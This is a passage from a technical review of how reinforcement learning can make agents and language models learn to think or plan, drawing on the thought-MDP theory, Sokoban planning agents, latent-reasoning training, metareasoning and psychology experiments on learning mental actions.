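- The agent can reach some positive reward from every state. Without one, it would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.
- The world stands still while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a mathematics question but not for driving a car.

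Hanna and Corrado also discount thinking and acting equally. They mention that an agent that can think $k$ times as fast as it acts could instead discount each thought by only $\gamma^{1/k}$.

### Why the best policy never thinks

The first result is that an optimal policy takes no thought actions. For example, an optimal agent asked for 47 + 38 + 26 writes 111 without thinking first. To prove this, suppose an optimal policy did think in some world state $s$. Thoughts earn no reward, so it must eventually act, say after $k$ thoughts, when it has reached thought state $\tilde\tau$. Its value at the start is then $\gamma^k v(s,\tilde\tau)$. But the thought state has no effect on the world, so the agent could have behaved from the start exactly as it does from $\tilde\tau$ onward and collected the same rewards $k$ steps sooner. This contradicts the policy's optimality.

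This argument has limited relevance to language models. If training does not discount rewards, delaying them does not reduce the return, so the argument shows only that thinking is unnecessary. The proof also allows any policy, including one that the agent's network can't compute.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task where this limit matters. The input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and the model has to name the end of the chain that contains it. Assuming limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no transformer (the usual architecture for language models) of fixed depth can do this reliably in one step for every chain length. A fixed number of written steps doesn't help either. But if a transformer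 may write as many steps as it needs, even one with a single layer can get arbitrarily close to perfect by following the chain link by link, so the best policy that such a network can represent involves thinking.

### When learning selects a thought

Even where an optimal agent would not think, a learning agent might. To study this, Hanna and Corrado use policy iteration, an idealized procedure that most model-free methods approximate. It first works out the exact value of the current policy in every situation. Then, in every situation, it switches to whichever action is best if the current policy takes over afterwards. The two kinds of action have the values

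$$q_\pi(s,\tau,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v_\pi(s',\tau)],\qquad q_\pi(s,\tau,c)=\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')$$

where $a$ is an environment action and $c$ is a thought action that leads to thought state $\tau'$.

Suppose the agent has been acting in the situation $(s,\tau)$, and the improvement step now makes it think instead, which moves it to $(s,\tau')$. The main theorem states that $v_\pi(s,\tau')$ must then be greater than $v_\pi(s,\tau)$, so learning selects the thought only if the agent already behaves better after having it. To be selected, the thought must have a higher value than every environment action, including the one the agent was already taking. The thought's value is $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$ and that action's value is $v_\pi(s,\tau)$. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, $v_\pi(s,\tau')$ must also be greater than $v_\pi(s,\tau)$.

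Improving the answers doesn't always make thinking worth reinforcing, because thinking also delays the reward. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time after computing a partial sum, and the partial sum takes one step with $\gamma=0.9$, then thinking is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This is more than the value of guessing immediately with a 40% success rate, but less than the value of guessing with an 85% success rate, even though the answers after thinking are still more accurate.

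The same reasoning applies to a series of thoughts. The agent keeps thinking only while another thought would raise the value of its position enough to make up for the delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, the increase must be more than 11%.

### The corridor, iteration by iteration

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theorem with a corridor of ten cells and a goal at the right end. The agent has two thought states. In the bad one it always walks left, away from the goal, and in the good one it always walks right. One thought action takes it from the bad state to the good one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

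The table shows what the agent does when it starts in the bad thought state, and the value of its position in the cell furthest from the goal. The values are for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for the step into the goal and keeps its current action when two are equally good.

| Iterations | Behavior in the bad thought state | Value nine steps from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Walks left | 0 |
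| 1 | Switches thought state, then walks right (next to the goal, it just steps right) | 0.387 |
| 4 | Walks straight to the goal from the four nearest cells, switches first elsewhere | 0.387 |
| 10 | Walks right everywhere without thinking | 0.430 |

In the first iteration, walking right without thinking is worth nothing in most cells, because the old policy would turn the agent around in the next cell. Thinking is worth $0.9^9$, or 0.387, because it switches the agent to a policy that already works. Thinking then becomes unnecessary one cell at a time, starting from the goal. In a given cell, walking right without thinking is better than thinking only once the agent no longer needs to think in the next cell. Until then, walking first would only delay the thought by a step.

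The agent in this example never thinks at the start, yet thinking is the first thing it learns. It can learn this because policy iteration calculates the exact value of every action, including the ones the agent never takes. A policy gradient that learned only from the agent's own attempts would not improve from the same starting point, since the agent would keep walking left and never earn a reward. The theorem therefore describes what happens once the learner knows the value of a thought, but not how it learns that value.

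### Finding the first success

A further result deals with exploration. It uses the effective horizon, a measure of how hard a task is to learn that Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2023. For tasks with a goal, they bound it by

$$H\le 1+\log_{|\mathcal A|}\frac{\log 2T}{p}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the length of an attempt, and $p$ is a lower bound on the chance that the untrained policy reaches the goal, whatever its next action. A larger $p$ means a shorter horizon and an easier task.

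Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability at least $p_0$ if it stays in its initial thought state and at least $p_1$ in another one, and that it switches with probability at least $p_c$. Hanna and Corrado show that thinking lowers the bound on the horizon if

$$p_c\cdot p_1>p_0$$

Suppose a model guesses the answer to a long calculation correctly once in a million attempts, but gets it right half the time after writing out the steps, which it does once in a thousand attempts. The product is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which is 500 times $p_0$, so most successes come from the rare attempts with written steps. In the easier sum, where the model wrote partial sums 10% of the time, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, below the 0.4 for guessing. The condition fails there, yet partial sums have a large positive advantage and training will strengthen them. The condition matters mainly when direct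 attempts almost never succeed, and even then it compares bounds on difficulty, which may be far from the actual training times.

### Partial sums in eleven language models

If the theory applies to language models, a model should do better from a thought state that contains some intermediate steps. To test this, Hanna and Corrado gave eleven open models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the prompt ended with the sum and an equals sign. In the other, they appended the correct partial sums, so one prompt ended with "20018 + 6850 =".

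| Model | Bare sum | With partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.20% | 71.20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6.80% | 36.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.06% | 96.10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.90% | 95.20% |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.30% | 28.50% |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.20% | 60.70% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 4.90% | 91.50% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.50% | 85.20% |

The other three models also improved, by 41 to 49 percentage points. Hanna and Corrado conclude that these models are primed for reinforcement learning to strengthen thinking, but they did not train any of them, so they tested only a precondition for that outcome.

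The test also favors thinking, because summing five numbers takes four additions and the prompt supplies the correct results of the first three. A model that had to write its own partial sums could make a mistake at each one. If every addition succeeded as often as the last one did, Qwen2.5-7B would get about 85% of the sums right (0.961 to the fourth power), still far above 5%. But Qwen2.5-3B would get only 1.8% right, which is less than its 6.8% without help. This calculation is rough, since the earlier additions involve smaller numbers and may be easier, but it suggests that the theorem's condition could fail for some of these models when they have to produce the thoughts themselves. The test also doesn't measure how often the models would start writing partial sums unprompted.

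Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models, which have two modes that share the same weights. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before answering. In non-thinking mode, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would go, and the model writes a much shorter response. They trained only the non-thinking mode and rewarded only the final answer. On 90 competition problems, the largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode, so a much better policy was available in the same weights, as the theorem requires.

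Zhu and colleagues tested whether the longer responses were instead a new skill that only looked like the old one. They identified eight directions in each layer's activations that separate the two modes. As the trained model wrote its answers, they reset its activations along these directions to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy, whereas resetting eight directions chosen for their overall variation removed 22%. The accuracies come from two attempts per problem, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the interventions is large.

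Zhu and colleagues also examined how a reward for right answers could have favored thinking. Within each group of answers to the same question, the right ones resembled thinking mode only slightly more than the wrong ones, by about three percentile points on average. This weak association was enough for one gradient step computed from the answers' advantages to move the model's activations towards thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved slightly the other way.

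Training doesn't always lead a model to think. Li and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained models that handle both images and text and let them learn either to think or not to. Whether a model ended up thinking depended on how capable it was.

### Letters as thoughts in a gridworld

Hanna and Corrado's other experiment does include reinforcement learning, on a five-by-five grid. Besides moving, the agent can output the letters A, B and C, which have no effect on the grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that kept outputting A or B at random. This agent headed for the lower right corner after an A and for the upper left corner after a B. The transformer learned the same associations because its own earlier outputs were part of its input.

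They then gave it a new task, C, to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left one. Success earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They compared four agents, with or without the earlier training and with or without permission to output letters, and ran each one five times.

The pretrained agent that could use letters learned fastest by a wide margin. It learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. At first about 30% of its actions were letters, and this share fell to about 15%, or roughly two letters in a fourteen-step episode. Neither of the two agents without pretraining learned the task, although one of them could use letters.

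The pretrained agent without letters also began to learn, though much more slowly. Hanna and Corrado had not expected this. They found that ordinary moves could serve the same purpose as a letter. After two or three moves down in a row, the agent tended to continue to the lower right corner. Such sequences were harder to discover than a single letter.

The grid is a toy problem designed so that thinking would help. Before any reinforcement learning, Hanna and Corrado checked that forcing the agent to output A at the start and B at the first corner made it more likely to succeed. When they also blocked it from outputting letters on every other step, so that it switched skills less often, it succeeded almost every time. The agent already had the two skills it needed and only had to learn from reward when to use them.

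### The value of a computation

Researchers who built game-playing programs faced a similar question decades earlier. Before each move, a program can examine one more line of play, which takes time and scores no points. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general answer, known as rational metareasoning, in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the basic idea to Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968.

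The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the idea to chains of thought, describes an agent with beliefs $b$ that a computation $c$ changes to $b'$. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

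where $U(a\mid b)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given those beliefs. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value it stops thinking and acts.

In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent chooses between two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option once before choosing. If the simulation succeeds, the agent's estimate of that option's success rate rises to 5/9 and it picks that option. If the simulation fails, it picks the known option. Its expected success rate is the average of 5/9 and 1/2, or about 0.528, compared with 0.5 without thinking. The simulation is therefore worth running if the penalty for running it is less than about 0.028.

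A rule that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it may take several computations to change the agent's choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which allows for further computations after the first. Still, Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the benefit of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing the true success rates would be worth 0.083, so at a cost of 0.01 per simulation the agent would run at most about eight simulations on average.

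Around 1990, Russell tested the approach on the board game Othello, in a paper now online as *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013). His program won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about one sixtieth as many positions.

Hanna and Corrado's condition has nearly the same form. If the agent already takes the best available environment action, policy iteration selects a thought when $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$ is greater than $v_\pi(s,\tau)$, which one can rearrange as

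$$\big[v_\pi(s,\tau')-v_\pi(s,\tau)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,v_\pi(s,\tau')>0$$

The first term is the improvement and the second is the loss from the delay. In practice, metareasoning and reinforcement learning differ in when the agent estimates these quantities. A metareasoning agent estimates them before each thought, but doing this perfectly can take more computation than it saves, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018). A reinforcement learning agent estimates them during training and stores the result as a habit, which may not suit the particular question it faces.

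Training can also reward the improvement directly. In *RLP* (2025), a language model writes a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the actual next token after the thought divided by its probability under a slowly updated copy of the model that did not think. A thought that doubles the probability receives a reward of about 0.69. Thinking then has its own reward, but the model still has to sample a thought to receive it.

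### Where the good thoughts come from

In metareasoning, the designer supplies the thoughts an agent can have. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) describes an agent that chooses from a known set of actions and a given set of deliberation steps. Russell's Othello program also relied on statistics gathered beforehand about how much better the best follow-up move tends to be. The designer knows before the program runs that such deliberation steps are useful because they provide evidence about which action is best.

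A thought in Hanna and Corrado's model need not provide any evidence. The letter A contains no information about the grid, and it helps only because earlier training tied a useful behavior to it. Hanna and Corrado assume the agent already has the better behavior. They suggest that language models acquire it through pretraining on many tasks, and they leave open how other kinds of agent would acquire it.

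Ran-Milo and colleagues show that the initial ability can be slight. They analysed a simplified single-layer transformer that received reward only for naming the correct end of the chain. The model could also earn this reward wastefully, such as by wandering back and forth until it reached the end. Policy gradient nevertheless amplified a minimal initial competence into the efficient method of following the chain link by link, which also worked on longer chains than those in training. The model learned this method only if enough of the training questions started near the end of a chain. As the share of these easy questions approached zero, the model barely changed even after exponentially long training.

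Training therefore had to build up the skill of traversing a long chain fully, rather than just find a thought that activated it. It could do this because short traversals already succeeded often enough to earn reward. In the thought MDP, too, each improvement step compares a thought with the agent's current behavior, so a thought that is useless now can become useful once the agent behaves better after it. But the agent has to practise that behavior to improve it, which it can only do if it sometimes enters the thought state.

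## Experiments on small agents that learn to plan inside the network

An agent in the thought MDP has to enter a thought state before it can improve what it does there, but a network that plans within its activations runs the same computation before every move, whether or not that computation amounts to planning yet. Backpropagation can adjust the computation without a random trial. Researchers have mostly used Sokoban to test whether planning can arise this way. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

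### A network with time to compute

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. It received no reward for planning itself and had no separate model for predicting what a move would do.

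The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has memory cells laid out like the puzzle grid, with a small set for each region. In the main version, a stack of three layers runs three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". The ticks are deterministic and only the move is sampled, so credit reaches the ticks by backpropagation from the probability of the chosen move. Credit can also reach them from the critic, because the same network estimates future reward, and foreseeing where the boxes will end up should improve that estimate.

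After a billion steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels. Two networks whose structure imitates planning did worse. I2A, which simulates future moves, solved 84%, and VIN, which mirrors a standard planning algorithm, solved 56%. But a large network with no recurrence solved 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

The better evidence came when Guez and colleagues gave the trained agent extra time to compute by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It saw nothing new while it waited, yet its success rate on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid arrangement, did not improve when made to wait.

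The agent also needed varied training levels. When it trained on only 1,000 levels, it solved a smaller share even of those than it did when it trained on more. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set of levels progresses naturally from easy to hard, and that a network can learn a level only if it sometimes succeeds on it. Backpropagation may remove the need for the agent to find a plan by chance, but its moves still have to earn some reward by chance.

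### Reading the plan from the activations

Waiting might help for some reason other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations of a DRC agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

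They guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The board doesn't show these facts, since they depend on what the agent goes on to do. To test the guess, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed a plan by itself. Control probes received the contents of the square instead of activations.

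Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over the five possible answers, the probes on the last layer scored 0.85 for the agent's steps and 0.87 for the boxes, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 for the controls. When the probes for the agent's steps also took input from the eight neighbouring squares, the control's score doubled to 0.46, but the score from activations rose only to 0.90. Most of the information about a square's future was therefore in the activations for that square.

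Decoding all the squares gives a map of arrows showing the agent's intended routes. Over successive ticks, the arrows extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. In some levels the agent first represented a short route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in some levels but not others. These are selected examples, so the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it has them.

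A more systematic test used levels with a long corridor. One box and its target are at the far end, and another box and its target are side by side at the entrance. Pushing the nearby box onto its target is tempting, but it permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time with corridors of length 2, two forced waiting steps at length 10, and three at length 14. This is what you would expect from a search that works back from the far end a few squares at a time.

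### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether it affected behavior. They built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

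| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets of directions. The effect on the box's route is therefore uncertain in the first layer but large in the last. Edits could also improve the agent's play. In 200 levels similar to the corridor ones, the agent solved none without waiting, but adding the right arrow at the entrance let it solve some immediately.

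*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how a DRC plans. Some channels of its hidden state represent paths, and small convolution kernels extend those paths.

### When the planning appeared

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. Most of the plan representation formed during this first fifth of training, and it improved slightly afterwards. The copies with the most readable plans also solved the most additional levels when made to wait. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result for a separately trained DRC, in which waiting began to help within 70 million steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve more medium levels without extra time.

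These results suggest that ordinary gradient training can build planning gradually, without a specific reward for planning. Partial plans are useful in Sokoban because foreseeing a single box's route can help the agent earn a point long before it can plan a whole level. But the checkpoints show only that readable plans and the benefit of waiting developed together. Nobody has traced the individual updates that built the search.

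The conditions also favored learning to plan, because the network's memory had the same layout as the puzzle, the network could repeat a computation before each move, and there were plenty of easy levels. Not all of these conditions are essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that played Sokoban and in a DRC that played a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

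### Imaginary moves as actions

An agent can also plan by taking explicit actions inside a model of the world. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) gave an agent a learned model of Sokoban and had it make 19 imaginary moves before each real one. After any imaginary move, it could return to the current position and try a different sequence. Imaginary moves earned no reward. To keep them from discounting the real reward more heavily, Chung and colleagues spread the discount for one real move over all twenty steps, so a factor of 0.97 per real move became about 0.9985 per step.

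The imagined moves are sampled internal actions, so the policy gradient can directly raise the probability of imagining a particular push. No gradient passes back through the world model. The world model learns from recorded play to predict the consequences of moves, while the agent learns from reward which moves to imagine and how to use the results.

After 50 million frames, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. The DRC solved about 93% after the same number of frames, so the imaginary moves gave little advantage over computation inside the network, but they do make the plan easier to inspect. The trained agent abandoned an imagined sequence of moves once it reached an unsolvable position, and it chose its real moves partly by how often it had tried them in imagination and how well they had turned out.

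The agent always makes imaginary moves because the design requires 19 of them, and it picks from the same few directions as in the real game. Learning to use these moves is harder. Chung and colleagues normally gave the agent hints that summarized the lines of play tried so far. An agent with its own memory could learn to plan without the hints, but an agent with neither failed. An agent with memory also failed if it lacked both the hints and a rough guide to which positions and moves were promising. An extra reward for finding good imaginary lines sped up early learning only slightly, so the reward from the real game was enough to teach planning once these aids were in place.

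### Writing to memory

A simpler internal action is to change a bit of memory that the agent can read later. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a cart that has to drive to a loading point and back but can't see whether it is loaded. The agent has one bit of memory and two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. Under a good policy, the agent sets the bit at the unloading point, drives right until it reaches the load, clears the bit and drives left.

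The best policy in a thought MDP never thinks. Hanna and Corrado point out that the agent in their model already sees everything relevant about the current state. The cart needs a record of the past, so its best policy has to write to memory. *The act of remembering* (2020) gives a general definition of such memories and notes that, with an expressive enough memory, a policy that uses only the current observation and the memory can be as good as any other.

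Setting the bit is a sampled action. One of the two learning algorithms that Peshkin and colleagues compared, called VAPS, assigns credit to action $u$ in situation $x$ in proportion to

$$N_{x,u}-\mathbb{E}[N_{x,u}]$$

where $N_{x,u}$ is the number of times the agent took the action during the attempt, and the second term is the number its policy would predict. This is the softmax update added up over an attempt. If the agent is in the same situation four times and sets the bit three times, when its policy gives that action a probability of 0.25, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. If the probability had been 0.75, the difference would have been zero.

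The other algorithm, SARSA, moves the value of every action taken towards the reward that followed. Both algorithms usually found the shortest solution to the basic cart problem. Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point, where picking up the load led to a penalty. VAPS consistently came close to the best policy in 1,000 attempts, but SARSA did not. When a good policy picked up the wrong load by chance, SARSA assigned equal blame to every action in the attempt, while VAPS assigned more to the unusual one.

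### Making hidden thoughts random

Some recent language models reason in latent thoughts, vectors that they feed back into themselves without first turning them into words. If the network computes these vectors deterministically, every attempt at a question contains the same thought, so there is no alternative whose reward can be compared with it. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) identifies this lack of randomness as an obstacle to reinforcement learning by trial and error. Backpropagation from the answer can still adjust the thought, as it does in the DRC.

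The usual remedy is to add noise, which turns a computed step into a sampled one. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to mixtures of word vectors, which makes it possible to train latent chains of thought hundreds of steps long. The trained models performed best when they switched to reasoning in ordinary words at test time.

You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They run each latent step several times, compute the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the results, and score the vector $h$ that the model used as if it came from a bell curve:

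$$\log\tilde\pi(h)=-\frac{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. This score replaces a word's log-probability in the policy gradient. If an attempt has a positive advantage, the update moves the network's average thought towards the one that led to success.

You et al. tested two latent reasoning methods on two small models and three sets of arithmetic problems. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose in all twelve cases, by as much as 12 percentage points (from 45% to 57%). But accuracy on a single attempt without dropout rose by only 0.1 to 2.7 points on average, depending on the model and method. The training mainly made random variation more productive and improved the model's default reasoning much less.

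A good latent thought can still lead to a wrong answer by chance. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples several answers from each thought and credits the thought with their average reward. With a budget of eight answers per question, two thoughts with four answers each gave 84.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 82.5% for four thoughts with two answers each. The method adds noise to the thoughts because, without it, all the thoughts for a question would be the same, and any difference in their credit would come from luck in the answers. Removing the noise lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Across five benchmarks, the method beat an earlier latent reasoning method by about one point on both models tested.

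Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, leave the hidden steps deterministic and change how credit reaches them. They train a looped language model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces each word. Standard training raises the probability that the last loop assigns to each word in a successful answer, and the earlier loops get credit only through backpropagation. Williams and Tureci instead compute a word distribution after every loop and raise the word's probability in all of them.

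On four sets of mathematics problems, this raised the larger model's average score from 29.6% with standard training to 40.5%. It is less clear whether the model's hidden reasoning improved. The new objective rewards the early loops for reaching the final word sooner, which may not be the most useful thing for them to compute. It also led to shorter answers, which are an advantage in this test because it limited answers to competition problems to 3,072 tokens.

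### Sampling a whole plan at once

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of internal actions solving an exploration problem. They trained a network to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. Without seeing rewards or descriptions of the goals, the network learned to represent which location an agent was heading for. They then gave it new tasks with longer sequences in new orders, and rewarded it only for completing the whole sequence. Sampling one move at a time, the network succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reinforce.

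Kobayashi and colleagues froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to adjust its activations. Each adjustment made the first network steer the agent toward a particular location, and a learned switch controlled when the next adjustment replaced it. Reinforcement learning then sampled these adjustments instead of individual moves. A few choices now determined a whole attempt, and the agent learned to complete the sequences reliably in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot.

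One version of the agent, trained to test what the switch contributed, picked a new adjustment at every step. It also succeeded fairly often at the start, so it had successes to learn from, but it failed to learn within a million attempts. With so many choices in each attempt, the reward was a much noisier signal of which ones had mattered. Another version trained both networks together from scratch instead of freezing the first, and its success rate stayed close to zero. The original agent could explore whole plans only because its first network had already learned the parts from other agents' behavior.

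## Experiments on people learning the value of mental actions

Psychologists have tested whether people learn mental actions from reward as well as they learn movements. Researchers can't observe thoughts directly, so many experiments tie them to visible actions, such as typing an answer or clicking a mouse.

Reward can strengthen some mental steps. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) rewarded people for setting a certain goal or for bringing a certain option to mind. They kept doing so even when they knew the reward was irrelevant to the current task. But Morris found no such habit in how people chose between sequences of button presses they had memorized as units.

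### Adding and subtracting for money

*The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior* (Hitchcock and Frank, 2024) compared mental actions with movements. In the mental condition, people saw an abstract image and two numbers, such as 18 and 3, and typed either the sum or the difference. For each image, one operation earned more reward, and people had to learn which. In the motor condition, they typed either the letters at the top of the screen or those at the bottom. The numbers and letters changed on every trial, so nobody could learn a fixed sequence of keys.

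The odds of reward were the same in both conditions. For the easiest images, the better action was rewarded 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. People saw each image 40 times with feedback and then took a test without feedback. In a second experiment, the mental actions were putting letters in alphabetical or reverse order, and the motor task used numbers, so a difficulty with arithmetic could not explain both results. Hitchcock and Frank recruited 300 people and analysed data from 263, after excluding those who chose at random or kept repeating one action.

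| | Effect of mental condition on accuracy (log-odds) | People more accurate with mental actions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, learning | −0.18 | 37.6% |
| Experiment 1, test | −0.46 | 32.8% |
| Experiment 2, learning | −0.17 | 39.1% |
| Experiment 2, test | −0.35 | 35.5% |

All four effects are statistically significant but modest. If the regression codes the two conditions one unit apart, as is usual, a person who picks the better movement 75% of the time would pick the better mental action about 71% of the time during learning in the first experiment, and about 65% in the test.

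People might do worse with mental actions because they learn weaker values for them, or only because the actions are harder to perform. Hitchcock and Frank favour the first explanation. They scored people on whether they chose the better operation, not on their arithmetic, and the gap persisted in the test, when a fresh memory of the last reward could no longer help. The extra difficulty during learning also did not improve later recall, although it often does. But people also had to perform the mental operation in the test, which could have interfered with recalling which was better.

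To look for a cause, Hitchcock and Frank fitted several learning models. The best was a form of Q-learning in which learned values fade. On each trial, every value except that of the action just taken moves back towards a starting value:

$$Q_{t+1}=(1-\phi)\,Q_t+\phi\,Q_{\text{prior}}$$

In the first experiment, the median decay rate $\phi$ was 0.16 for mental actions and 0.13 for movements. At these rates, after ten trials on other images, a person would retain about 17% of what they had learned about a mental action, compared with 25% for a movement. In the second experiment, the rates were 0.20 for mental actions and 0.16 for movements.

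Hitchcock and Frank interpret the faster decay as a sign of impaired credit assignment, but the evidence is indirect, because ordinary forgetting would also look like faster decay. The difference in decay rates was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.089), and when they tested the fitting procedure on simulated participants, it got the direction of the difference right only 71% of the time.

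Working memory may be part of the explanation. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository describes two experiments in which people learned general choices, which they could carry out in several ways, more slowly than specific movements. They sometimes credited rewards to the movement instead of the choice. According to the abstract, the second experiment showed that the slower learning came from weaker use of working memory, not slower reinforcement learning. The letters kept changing in Hitchcock and Frank's motor condition, so it also required a general choice, and generality alone probably doesn't explain their result. But doing a sum takes up working memory that people might otherwise use to link the reward to the choice.

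*Understanding the heterogeneity in learning mental actions* (Pandey, Chang and Hitchcock, 2025) found the same average gap with a more reliable version of the task. Again, 37% to 38% of people did better with mental actions. They tended to score high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

### Paying to look ahead

Planning takes a series of mental steps, whereas adding or subtracting takes only one. To study how people learn to plan, Falk Lieder, Frederick Callaway, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues charge them for each look ahead. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard task. A spider starts at the centre of a web and takes three steps along one of six paths, collecting or losing money at each location. The amounts are hidden, but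 before the spider moves, the player can click on any location to reveal its amount for $1 in game money.

In the most common version, the largest gains and losses, up to $48, are at the ends of the paths. The best strategy is to click on the end points until a $48 gain appears and then go there. Many people instead start by checking the nearest locations, where there is little to gain or lose.

Choosing clicks is a form of metareasoning, and each click resembles an internal action because it changes what the player knows without moving the spider. Unlike most thoughts, though, a click has a visible price and an immediate, visible result. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this way of observing people may disturb their normal decision-making. The record of clicks would also miss any thinking people do without clicking, for example about how the web is laid out.

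To measure learning, Jain and colleagues compiled 79 planning strategies, ranging from not planning at all to searching backward from the best end point. For each strategy, they calculated how likely it was to produce any given series of clicks. They then inferred the most probable sequence of strategies across a person's rounds, assuming people often repeat their previous strategy. The method identified the right strategy in 80% of rounds played by simulated players.

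An experiment with 164 people compared kinds of feedback in a task where clicks stood for mental steps. People who received feedback on their clicks used a near-optimal strategy 58% of the time, compared with 31% for those who received no extra feedback and 24% for those who received feedback on their moves. Feedback on the mental step therefore worked much better than feedback on the resulting action. But the feedback on clicks also showed which click the best strategy required, so it combined reward with instruction.

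### Fitting learning rules to clicks

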